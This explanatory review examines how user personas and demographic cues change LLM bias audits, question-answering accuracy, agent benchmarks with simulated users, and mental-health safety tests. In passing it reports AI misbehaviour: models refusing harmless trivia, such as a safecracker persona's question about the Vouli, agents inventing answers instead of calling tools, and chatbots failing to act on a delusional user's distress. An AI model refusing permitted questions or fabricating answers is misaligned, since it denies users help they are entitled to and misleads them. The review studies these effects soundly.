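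| Kind of cue | One form | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| Name | System prompt: "The user's name is…" | User's message: "My name is…" |
| Explicit mention | System prompt: "The user is…" | User's message: "I am…" |
| Earlier conversation | A real person's chat with a model | A synthetic chat in which a model plays the user |

Every cue has five variants per persona, such as five names or five conversations. The names come from North Carolina's voter register, and at least 90% of the people with each name share the attribute it is meant to signal. No name signals that someone is non-binary this reliably, so the researchers used unisex names and warned readers to interpret those results carefully.

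The 1,666 questions include 500 requests for advice, with 100 each on health, legal rights, government benefits, politics and pay. Another 500 are medical claims that the model must call true or false. A further 500 are posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where the model's answer counts as correct if it matches the community's verdict on who was at fault. The remaining 166 ask the model to write a text on a political issue, and a judge rates the text's stance from 1 to 5.

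Seven models from 2024 and 2025 answered: GPT-4o-mini and two each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each gave three responses to every combination, for a total of 10,495,800 responses (7 × 1,666 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 3). Another 34,986 responses without any persona serve as a baseline.

### High correlations and different conclusions

The analysis treats the five kinds of advice as separate tasks, for a total of eight. Comparing groups on three attributes in each task gives 24 comparisons per cue. Results under the six cues correlate above .9, but the number of significant group differences ranges from 1 with names in the system prompt to 20 with explicit mentions in the user's message. Real conversations, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, produce 9.

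An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Younger and older users ask five yes-or-no questions, and the table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, younger and older users | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Explicit mention, younger users | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Explicit mention, older users | 15 | 35 | 55 | 75 | 95 |

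Within each age group, the questions rank in the same order under both cues, so the rank correlation between cues is exactly 1. But the explicit mention creates a 5-point gap between the groups, while the names create none. Pooling both groups' results still gives a correlation of .98 between cues, because the questions differ from each other by far more than 5 points.

In the salary task, the correlations between cues are all above .98, which Weeber and colleagues take to mean that the cues have little impact. However, when users state their age in the message, the models recommend $7,849 more on average to users aged 55 and over than to those under 35. When users only give a name, the difference is $58. The correlations probably stay high because salaries vary so much between jobs that a shift of a few thousand dollars barely changes their order.

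The next table shows this gap and three others under all six cues. The gaps are in percentage points unless marked in dollars, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 1% level.

| Gap between groups | Explicit, user | Explicit, system | Real chat | Synthetic chat | Name, user | Name, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to seek medical care: 55+ minus 18–34 | 13.1* | 10.5* | 0.3 | −1.6* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
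| Told to seek medical care: Black minus White | 8.9* | 5.3* | 1.3* | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Correct on Reddit posts: White minus Black | 4.0* | 1.1* | −1.2* | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recommended salary: 55+ minus 18–34 | $7,849* | $5,286* | −$177 | $276 | $58 | $78 |

Doctors had checked that the right answer to the medical questions doesn't depend on who is asking, so the gaps in the first two rows count as bias. An audit that used explicit mentions would find serious age bias, while one that used names would find almost none. On the Reddit posts, the models agree with the community more often for White users when users state their race, but more often for Black users when the cue is a real conversation.

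Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit self-description as a request to personalise the answer, even when the description is irrelevant to the question. They also think the user's message has more influence because it comes after the system prompt, though they note Neumann and colleagues found more bias with system prompts. Few people state their ethnicity before asking about overtime pay, so explicit mentions probably overstate the differences most users would encounter. The system-prompt version is more realistic than it looks, because an assistant with a memory feature may store such facts about its user.

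Results vary almost as much by task as by cue. With six cues and three attributes, each task has 18 comparisons. The Reddit posts show significant differences in 11 of them, medical advice in 10, medical claims in 6, and political questions and political writing in 3 each. These counts partly reflect the number of questions, since a test on 500 Reddit posts can detect smaller gaps than one on 100 medical questions. The 10 for medical advice is therefore more striking than the 11 for Reddit posts. The gap between the two medical tasks suggests that models adapt more to the user when giving advice than when checking a fact.

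### What the significance tests can support

For each comparison, Weeber and colleagues ran a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. When the averages did differ, they compared each pair of groups with a Tukey-Kramer test, which adjusts for the number of pairs. Both tests pool the responses from all seven models. On a task with 500 questions, each persona has up to 52,500 responses, so a gap of 0.6 points on the Reddit posts can be statistically significant.

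But each question appears 105 times per persona (seven models, five variants and three samples), and this clustering can make the pooled test overstate statistical significance. The test also doesn't pair the personas' responses to the same question, which makes it understate significance.

The pooled test can make the standard error too small or too large. For a task with 100 questions, 10,500 answers per persona and 50% "yes" answers, it gives the gap between two personas a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 10,500), or about 0.7 points. A paired analysis would compute the gap on each question and use the spread of those 100 gaps. If their standard deviation is 15 points, the standard error is 1.5 points, about twice the pooled figure. If it is 4 points, the standard error is 0.4 points.

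Neither analysis accounts for the small number of variants. Five real conversations represent all Black users, and the researchers held age and gender constant but did not control the conversations' topics. If several of the five concern politics, the models may be reacting to the topic and not to the person. Asking more questions would make the estimate for these five conversations more precise, but would reveal no more about other Black users.

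The lowest count, a single significant result for names in the system prompt, is weak evidence that the names have any effect. If they had none, 24 independent tests at the 1% level would still produce at least one significant result 21% of the time.

A significant gap for one cue and a non-significant gap for another do not show that the cues have different effects. Suppose one cue produces a gap of 3 points and another a gap of 2, each with a standard error of 1. Only the first gap is significant at the 1% level, but the gaps differ by just 1 point, and that difference has a standard error of 1.4. There is therefore no reason to think that the cues have different effects. Showing that they do requires a test of the difference between the gaps, which is an interaction between cue and group.

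Something similar happens in the benefits task. With real conversations, the models tell Hispanic users that they qualify for benefits 1.6 points less often than Black users, a statistically significant gap. With explicit mentions in the user's message, the gap is 1.0 point in the same direction and is not significant. The two estimates are similar, but an auditor who looked only at significance would think they contradict each other.

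One of the paper's findings has this weakness. Real conversations show significant differences in 9 comparisons, and another cue produces exactly the same set of significant differences in only 2 of them. Four ethnic groups form six pairs, and a small change in any pair near the threshold can break the match. The main conclusion is safer because it rests on large differences in the gaps themselves. The threshold cannot explain why the age gap in medical advice is 13.1 points with one cue and 0.2 with another, or why two significant gaps on the Reddit posts point in opposite directions.

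### Dialect and a direct comparison of cues

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared the gaps more directly and added dialect as a cue. The researchers ran 14.8 million prompts asking for health, legal and salary advice, with users presented as Black or White and male or female. The questions come from the same collection as Weeber and colleagues' advice tasks, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about other kinds of question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, a frontier model from December 2025.

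For the dialect cue, a language model translated the prompts into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". One native speaker reviewed all 546 translated phrases used in the prompts and corrected two.

Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the answer each question received without a cue from the answer it received with one, then correlated these changes across cues. This removes most of the influence of the questions, and the correlations are much lower than those between the answers themselves.

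| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation of changes |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | .99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | .92 |
| Names and explicit labels | .84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | .70 |
| AAVE and other kinds of cue | .49 |

Even these figures are weak evidence about bias, because much of the change in answers has nothing to do with race. The changes for Black and White users correlate at .98 when the kind of cue is the same, while the changes for a single group correlate at only .66 across different kinds of cue. Adding a Black name changes the answers in nearly the same way as adding a White one, so the .99 correlation between name lists does not show that the lists signal race equally well and may only reflect a consistent effect of inserting any name. In a repeated run on 150 health prompts per condition, GPT-5.2's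 rate of recommending care varied from 72% to 92% across the cue conditions, while most gaps between racial groups were a few percent.

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by that for White users, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. They calculated this ratio for each cue in nine combinations of task and model. They counted a reversal if two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This criterion compares the cues directly, rather than comparing whether each cue's result was statistically significant. Reversals occurred in 8 of the 9 combinations for race, including all three with GPT-5.2, and in 8 of 9 for gender. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio for race ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 across cues.

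Some of the reversals are tiny, however. In health advice from GPT-5.2, the female-to-male ratio ranged from 0.985 to 1.001 across cues, so the results differ only in whether they show a small gap or none. With hundreds of thousands of prompts per cue, even a 0.1% gap can be reliably distinguished from zero.

The paper also claims that an audit with a single cue would misstate the direction of the gap in a quarter to a third of cases, which is too strong. Its figures (32.4% for race and 22.6% for gender) count a cue as discordant if it points to a different conclusion from most of the others, and "no difference" is one of the possible conclusions. A cue that shows no gap therefore counts as disagreeing with one that shows a small gap, although neither has the direction wrong. In two of the nine combinations for race, five of the eight cues disagreed with the supposed majority, so there was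 no real consensus.

Dialect was the most divergent cue for race, departing from the majority in 6 of the 9 combinations. OLMo 2 recommended salaries about 8% lower to users who wrote in AAVE, but it never guessed that these users were Black when asked to guess their race, so the wording alone seems to have changed its advice. Llama 3.1 guessed Black for 14.5% of AAVE prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%, while both guessed Black for more than 99% of prompts that stated the user was Black.

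The dialect gap is not quite comparable with the others because the researchers compared AAVE with the original prompts in standard English, whereas they compared Black names with White names. Any unusual wording might have changed the answers. A dialect associated with White speakers would have been a closer match, though Tonneau and colleagues note that it would also signal region or social class. Their translations also replaced some place names with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago, in prompts where the location matters for the salary or the law. A lower figure is a problem for the person writing in AAVE whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Preventing a model from inferring race would not help if the model is reacting to grammar or an unfamiliar place name.

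Conversations have a similar problem, since they made the prompts four to seven times as long and raised their reading level by about five school grades. Tonneau and colleagues also cite later work by Neplenbroek and colleagues, which found that the topic of an earlier conversation is an important predictor of the advice that follows. Tonneau and colleagues recommend that auditors report results separately for each cue and check what else each cue conveys.

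### Facts that should not depend on the user

Questions with fixed answers avoid the dispute over whether advice should differ between people. *Who's Asking?* uses up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, including trivia (TriviaQA), harder questions about obscure facts (SimpleQA) and biomedical research questions (PubMedQA). Six models answered them with and without a first-person description of the user, such as one of an aspiring shipbroker. Some personas are on-topic, meaning people likely to ask that question, while off-topic personas are drawn at random from PersonaHub. Other personas vary in expertise, reading level and attitude.

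The study compares accuracy with McNemar's test, which takes advantage of the fact that the model answers the same questions both times. Let b be the number of answers that are right without the persona and wrong with it, and c the number that change from wrong to right. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 60 become wrong and 30 become right. Accuracy falls by 3 points and χ² is 10. If 200 become wrong and 170 become right, accuracy also falls by 3 points, but χ² is only 2.4. The second drop is not significant, even though four times as many answers changed. A stable accuracy score can therefore conceal many changed answers.

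Off-topic personas significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and never significantly raised it. They lowered the accuracy of all six models on PubMedQA. On-topic personas had mixed effects, with four significant gains and two losses. The table shows the percent accuracy of two Claude models. The older one was usually the most affected of the six.

| Dataset and model | No persona | On-topic | Off-topic | Sceptical | Credulous | Adversarial |
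|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 78.3 | 49.4 | 42.0 |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| SimpleQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 30.1 |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 31.4 | 29.4 | 25.8 |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 52.5 |

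The newer model is much steadier on trivia, but that doesn't make it robust in general. On SimpleQA, an off-topic user persona doesn't change its accuracy, but a sceptical or credulous one cuts it by about half. Testing only off-topic personas would have missed this drop. Both models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from models declining to answer rather than making false statements. The researchers sorted 2,000 cases in which an off-topic persona changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. When a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with illegal activities. A real user, or a simulated one in a longer conversation, could insist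 on an answer, but this test scores only the first reply.

This also complicates the result for sceptics. One sceptical persona is a historian who demands primary sources before accepting any claim. A model that cannot provide sources might reasonably hold back, but it gets no credit for caution. Each tested model also wrote its own personas, except the off-topic ones, so two models may have faced quite different descriptions of a "credulous" user. This makes comparisons between models less reliable.

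The effect was much smaller when the system prompt told the model that it was an objective assistant whose purpose was to give accurate, clear and concise answers. With off-topic personas, this instruction cut the relative change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SimpleQA accuracy from 22% to 0.3%. All the results in the table include the instruction, so a plain chat without it could show larger effects.

### The same question in a different writing style

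*Who's Asking?* changes the description of the user but not the wording of the question. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) instead varied the wording. They had a language model rewrite benchmark passages as 1,200 different people might have written them, then gave the rewritten text to the tested models without describing the writer. The personas combine 100 short descriptions from PersonaHub with 12 attributes, such as "elderly" or "less than high school-educated". Ten open-weight models answered questions from CoQA (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (common sense) and DS-1000 (data-science programming).

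Rewriting a passage in any style can damage it, so Truong and colleagues compared each persona's version with the same model's rewrite in Standard American English rather than with the original. They also used a language model to check whether the rewritten passage still supported the correct answer.

Scores for the worst quarter of personas were lower than for the best quarter by 20% on CoQA, 11% on CosmosQA and 28% on DS-1000. The paper reports these as percentage points, but its plots show relative changes, so the absolute differences are smaller. For example, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78% to 73% on CosmosQA and from 18% to 12% on DS-1000.

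Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them had less than a high-school education and four were elderly. The rewritten texts are a language model's imitations of such people's writing, and Truong and colleagues stress that they do not represent how these people really write. The result therefore cannot establish that less educated users get worse answers.

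Part of the gap between the best and worst personas comes from how the researchers selected them. If all 1,200 personas were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best and worst quarters would still differ by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise. Agreement between models helps separate real effects from noise, because random errors in one model should not recur in another. On CoQA, the models' persona scores correlate at .84, so some rewritten versions are harder for nearly all the models. The correlation is .44 on DS-1000 but only .07 on CosmosQA, where much of the 11% may be noise or specific to individual models.

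Another possible explanation for the high correlation on CoQA is that some rewritten passages lost information. In one example from the paper, the rewrite changes "iPad" to "tablet" and "Shanghai" to "China", and omits the daughter's name. CoQA scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, so a model that correctly answers "tablet" from the rewritten passage could lose marks if the reference answer is "iPad". This would affect every model in the same way.

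The check on the rewritten passages should catch many such cases, but it is imperfect. It keeps a passage if at least 75% of its questions still have a supported answer, and the model that ran the check for the main results accepted 13% of deliberately altered answers in a test. Truong and colleagues report that stricter filtering made no meaningful difference and that varying the set of accepted passages did not change which personas did worst. Some failures are clearly errors by the tested model. In one rewritten story, the narrator started learning Chinese with "thank you", but the model answered "ni hao", which means hello.

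The rankings of the ten models changed little, with most models moving only one or two places. Truong and colleagues argue that rankings would change more on a public leaderboard, where scores are closer together. In their simulation with the DS-1000 leaderboard, a model could fall 19 places or rise 14, depending on the personas. But the simulation changes one model's score and keeps its competitors' scores fixed. A fair comparison would give every model the same rewritten questions. Much of the movement would then probably disappear, because the same personas tend to lower many models' scores.

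## Agent benchmarks run with different simulated users

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and it often has to talk to someone before it can act. For example, a customer who wants a refund must give an order number and choose how to receive the money. Many agent benchmarks therefore include a simulated user. Evaluators give this user a goal and some facts, which the agent learns only if the user mentions them. The agent can look up and change records in a test environment. After the conversation, a program or a judge checks whether the records are in the state the goal requires.

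A persona controls what the user tells the agent, when, and how long the user keeps trying, so changing the persona changes the task even when the written goal stays the same. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for shopping and payment agents with three personas. The power user states every requirement at the start, the ambiguous user leaves out key information until the agent asks, and the confused user needs guidance and may misunderstand the replies. An agent can serve the power user without asking any questions, but with the ambiguous user it must notice what is missing and ask for it, which helps only if the user doesn't give up before answering.

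### The chance of succeeding every time

A shop that deploys an agent needs it to solve the same problem reliably, not just once. Benchmarks measure this with *pass^k*, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If a task has n runs, of which c succeed, then

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. A task that succeeds in two of three runs contributes 2/3 to pass^1, 1/3 to pass^2 and 0 to pass^3. (The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

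*ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure on 53 customer-support tasks about home appliances and furniture. GPT-4o had the highest pass^1, at 44.0%, with a pass^2 of 26.4% and a pass^3 of 17.0%. It therefore solved 9 tasks in all three runs, 15 in two, 13 in one and 16 in none. If every task had the same 44% chance of success, pass^3 would be only 8.5%. It is twice that because some tasks are easy enough for GPT-4o to solve every time. In a test with eight runs per task, it solved only four tasks every time.

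A persona can therefore affect pass^1 and pass^3 differently. If it lowers the success rate only on tasks that the agent already solved only some of the time, pass^1 falls and pass^3 stays the same.

### Eight kinds of customer

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the user by crossing three traits: calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen-Max simulated all eight resulting customers. The table gives the results in percent.

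| Emotion | Patience | Style | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0 | 38.3 | 30.0 |
| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1 | 31.0 | 20.0 |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0 | 29.9 | 20.0 |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6 | 29.9 | 25.0 |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

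The gap in pass^1 between the easiest and the hardest customer is 18.3 points. But these results cover only 20 tasks, which the researchers picked because personas significantly affect them. If personas made no difference to the other 33 tasks, the gap over the whole benchmark would be 18.3 × 20/53, or about 6.9 points. And if the researchers picked the tasks by looking at earlier results, some of the effect may have been due to chance.

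Averaged over the other two traits, pass^1 is 8.3 points higher with clear customers than with vague ones, 5.9 points higher with patient customers than with impatient ones, and 2.5 points higher with calm customers than with angry ones. Every pass^3 figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests three runs per task. On that assumption, chance variation between runs alone gives each difference a standard error of nearly 4 points, so only the effect of clarity is more than two standard errors from zero. Wang and colleagues report that anger can lead the agent to make up answers instead of calling its tools. That may happen in some conversations, but it has little visible effect on the scores, and average pass^3 is slightly higher with angry customers than with calm ones (23.8% against 22.5%).

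Impatience seems to lower the agent's score more when the customer is clear (9.3 points) than when the customer is vague (2.5 points). This could be a real interaction, since a vague customer may already make the agent fail the tasks that it would have failed with an impatient one. However, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it could also be due to chance.

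The row for the angry, patient, vague customer gives a pass^3 of 30.0% and a pass^2 of 29.9%. This is impossible, because whenever three runs succeed, any two of them do too, so pass^k cannot rise with k. Rounding is the likely cause, since with 20 tasks and three runs each, pass^2 moves in steps of 1.7 points and the nearest possible value is 30.0%. Equal values of pass^2 and pass^3 would still be odd, because they mean that no task succeeded in exactly two of the three runs, while every other row implies between three and seven such tasks. A copying error is also possible, so this row is not good evidence that anger makes no difference to reliability.

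GPT-4o was the only agent in this test, so the results show that its score depends on the simulated user, but not whether it would outrank another agent with every user.

### When another model plays the user

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several agents under several simulated users. The agents are phone assistants that offer help before anyone asks. The simulated user opens apps and moves from screen to screen as a person would. The assistant watches and may propose a task, such as adding soap to a shopping list after a roommate's message. It carries out the task only if the user accepts.

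The researchers varied the language model that plays the user, not the persona. They ran four assistants with each of three user models on 50 scenarios, four times per scenario. The table shows the percentage of proposals the user accepted and the percentage of scenarios that ended in success.

| Assistant | Accepted: GPT-5-mini as user | Accepted: Claude as user | Accepted: Qwen as user | Success: GPT-5-mini as user | Success: Claude as user | Success: Qwen as user |
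|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 49.5 | 80.0 | 45.5 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 34.7 | 77.0 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | 32.9 | 74.6 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6 | 23.9 | 76.4 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

Scores depend heavily on which model plays the user. The simulated user accepted Claude's proposals 49.5% of the time when Claude 4.5 Sonnet also played the user, and about 80% of the time when either of the other two models did. A strict user also makes assistants harder to tell apart. With Claude as the user, the three strongest assistants score within one point of each other on success.

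The turn limit may add to this effect. Users sometimes respond to a proposal by looking for more information. In the main experiment, with GPT-5-mini as the user, this happened with 17.8% of Claude's proposals, and in about two thirds of those cases the run reached the ten-turn limit before the user decided. A more cautious user would probably run out of turns more often, which would lower the assistant's score even if its proposals were good.

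The order of the assistants changes somewhat with the simulated user, although Nathani and colleagues report that it is the same with all three. On acceptance, Claude is always first and GPT-5 second, but the last two assistants change places. On success, only Qwen's last place is the same with all three users. Gemini 3 Flash trails Claude by 10.5 points when GPT-5-mini is the user but leads it by 8 points when Qwen is the user. Both gaps are about three times their standard errors, although those errors are rough estimates because there were only four runs.

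However, the Gemini figures may be mislabelled. With GPT-5-mini as the user on the full set of 143 scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 42.1% of scenarios and made proposals in 19.1% of turns, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro had 35.1% and 16.5%. On the 50 scenarios, the figures labelled Flash are 35.0% and 16.3%, almost the same as Pro's on the full set. The other three assistants made proposals about as often on the 50 scenarios as on the full set. If only the GPT-5-mini runs are mislabelled, the reversal partly compares two different Gemini models.

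### Users who delegate more or less

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) varies both the scenario and the persona. Its benchmark, Proactivity-Gym, has ten scenarios, such as travel, finance and shopping, each covering seven to ten simulated days. Every scenario has three personas who differ in how much they let the agent do alone. In the shopping scenario, the user needs a monitor and a cable for £160. The Reviewer wants to give approval before the agent even saves a purchase plan, the Planner lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the Operator lets it make the purchase.

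The researchers ran each of 23 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model as an agent, three times with every persona in every scenario. Average task scores ranged from 32.5 to 58.3 out of 100 across the ten scenarios but were similar across the three persona groups. The researchers also measured how often the agent went exactly as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing something, suggesting it or doing it. Agents did so on 28% to 63% of tasks, depending on the scenario, and more often for users who prefer to review than for users who prefer to delegate.

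Unlike the task scores, the second measure has a correct answer that depends on the persona. An agent that always asks for approval will often be right with a Reviewer and wrong with an Operator, even if it ignores the persona. When the user had delegated an action, agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, made none in 46%. The higher agreement with Reviewers may therefore reflect a general reluctance to act more than attention to what Reviewers want.

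These breakdowns average over all 23 combinations, so they show that scores depend on the scenario and the persona, but not whether the same agent would come first in each scenario and with each persona.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

A simulated user can forget its goal, give a wrong account number or say it is satisfied too soon. The agent then fails because of the simulated user's mistake. If some personas cause more of these errors than others, a benchmark will show a persona effect even when the agent serves all users equally well.

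Chuang and colleagues measured this directly. One judge attributed each failed conversation to an error by the user or the agent, and a second looked for user hallucinations, meaning statements that conflict with the facts in the scenario, the user's goal or the agent's replies.

| Persona | Failures due to the user | User hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 3.55% | 0.67% |
| Confused | 5.14% | 1.87% |
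| Ambiguous | 5.50% | 2.75% |

Each persona has 510 conversations, from ten runs of each of the 51 test scenarios. If these were independent, the difference between power and ambiguous users would be about 1.5 standard errors for user errors and about 2.6 for hallucinations, so the evidence for a difference in hallucinations is stronger. The study does not report how often the agent succeeded with each persona, so it doesn't show how much of any difference in success between personas such errors would explain.

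Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks with power users and 74% with ambiguous ones. Excluding the conversations that failed because of the simulated user raises these rates to 80/96.45 = 82.9% and 74/94.5 = 78.3%, which narrows the gap from 6 points to 4.6. User errors this frequent could explain a small persona effect, but not the 18-point effect in ECom-Bench. However, Qwen-Max may make more errors when simulating customers, and Wang and colleagues don't report its error rates.

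This correction can also remove valid conversations. Real customers misread instructions and quote the wrong order number, and a good agent helps them recover. An evaluator should discard a conversation if the simulator departed from its role, but keep it if the simulator played a confused person well. The judge has to make that distinction, and it is not always reliable. Two human experts and the judge all agreed on goal completion in 82.7% of a sample of conversations, so a difference of one or two points may not be meaningful.

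To test whether their results depended on the models running the simulation, Chuang and colleagues also repeated the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and then with it as the judge, the user and the simulated tools. Changing only the judge lowered completion rates by 5 to 12 points. The five agents ranked in the same order in all three set-ups, but the benefit of fine-tuning one of them ranged from 11.7 to 18.1 points. As with the phone assistants, readers need to know which models produced a score to interpret it.

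Faults elsewhere in a test can affect results more than the simulated user does. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined 4,320 runs on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service agents. The benchmark's scoring function replaces the agent's final records with those of the correct solution, without restoring them afterwards. Chen's own harness then scored each run again, reading the correct solution instead of the agent's records, and so passed many runs that had failed. Fixing this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first. The benchmark's own software does not read the records a second time, so its published scores are unaffected. After the correction, changing the simulated user's language made no clear difference to overall success, but one agent's runs broke down two to ten times as often in one language as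 in the other. The effect of language changed direction in a second task domain.

### Comparisons with real users

A simulated user that never contradicts its instructions may still behave unlike a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues (2026) found that agents' success rates with simulated users can differ from those with real users, and their title describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users". This difference would matter less if the agents' ranking stayed the same.

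Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, also tested whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users. They started from 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games, designs and similar products. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator reached a Kendall's τ of 0.67, which means about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the wrong order. Another, built on Claude Sonnet 5, reached 0.44, or about 10 wrong pairs.

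The simulator that ranked the agents better was less lifelike. The other, built on Sonnet 5, scored higher for matching the overall behaviour of real users (87 against 79 out of 100) and for staying true to the individual it represented (83 against 74). With only nine agents, the four-pair difference in ranking accuracy could be chance. The real-user ranking is also imperfect because the same language model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, which may inflate the agreement between their rankings.

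The transcripts show differences in behavior that a persona is supposed to control. One simulator wrote code in its messages 3.5 times as often as real users. In one session it told the agent which lines to fix, where the real user had only complained that the program was not updating. Another simulator dropped the real user's demand for an 8K image and approved a much smaller one. In a third example, one simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only prompts for making them. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so an evaluation with such a user would miss the difference between the agents.

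Existing tests of simulators do not reliably catch these problems. Zhou and colleagues planted ten faults, such as an altered goal, a swapped persona or an instruction to favour one agent, and applied the tests from three earlier studies. These tests detected five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism. Their combined scores were higher for users told to accept broken work than for normal users. Zhou and colleagues' own tests detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure responded to it. The new tests are also poor at separating individual faulty conversations from normal ones. When the best measure was set to let through only 5% of the faulty conversations, it kept only 10% of the normal simulated ones.

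One of the planted faults matters for any benchmark that takes its personas from real conversations, as ECom-Bench does. A customer in an old transcript may be angry because the agent was bad. If the persona treats that anger as part of the customer's character, the simulated user will stay critical of a new agent that does everything right.

People may also judge an agent's conduct differently from a model that rates it on their behalf. Oh and colleagues had language models rate how much each user would trust the agent, based on the user's persona and the conversations so far. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.25 out of 5, although it went exactly as far as the user wanted on only 52% of tasks. The researchers also asked 30 people to read a week of messages between a user and an agent and imagine being the user. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on the same scale when the agent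 stopped respecting the user's wishes about approval, even though its work was still correct. The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable, because the people read logs written for the study to contain clear-cut violations, but they suggest that the model judges were too forgiving.

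## Mental-health safety tests across simulated users

Researchers can't ethically put a person in crisis in front of a chatbot that may encourage self-harm, so they often test mental-health safety with simulated users. The results can depend on what the simulated person believes as well as how distressed they are. To separate the two, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested each persona in one conversation with a delusion and one without. Its main finding is that language models recognise a user's distress in both cases but often fail to act on it when the user is delusional.

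### The same person with and without a delusion

The researchers collected 40 accounts of real people whose delusions grew during long use of chatbots, taken from news stories, court filings and medical case reports. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to recombine details into 30 personas aged 17 to 68. Ten personas believe they are in a real relationship with the chatbot (the *emotional dependence* theme), eleven believe it is conscious or godlike (*sentient AI*), and nine believe they have a divine mission (*spiritual messianic*).

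Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, plays the persona for 16 turns. Its instructions take the conversation from casual chat through mild and moderate distress to a harm phase, in which the user hints at suicide, self-harm or hurting someone else. Of the three distress trajectories, one spends four turns in each phase, one stays longer in moderate distress, and one in mild distress. All three end with four turns in the harm phase.

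Each persona follows each trajectory twice with each of six tested models, once in a distress-only version and once in a delusion version. Both versions open with the same casual messages. The simulated user receives distress instructions in both, and the delusion version adds a core belief and directions for expressing it in each phase. For example, a 22-year-old barista has stopped eating real meals after a breakup. In the delusion version, she explains that she doesn't need food because the chatbot fills her up emotionally.

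This gives 1,080 conversations (30 personas × 3 trajectories × 2 versions × 6 tested models). The study's total of 4,200 also includes tests of prompts meant to make the models safer.

The matched design keeps the users' ages, jobs and troubles the same on both sides of the comparison, so these can't explain a difference in the replies. They might have explained one if the researchers had compared delusional personas with a separate group of distressed ones.

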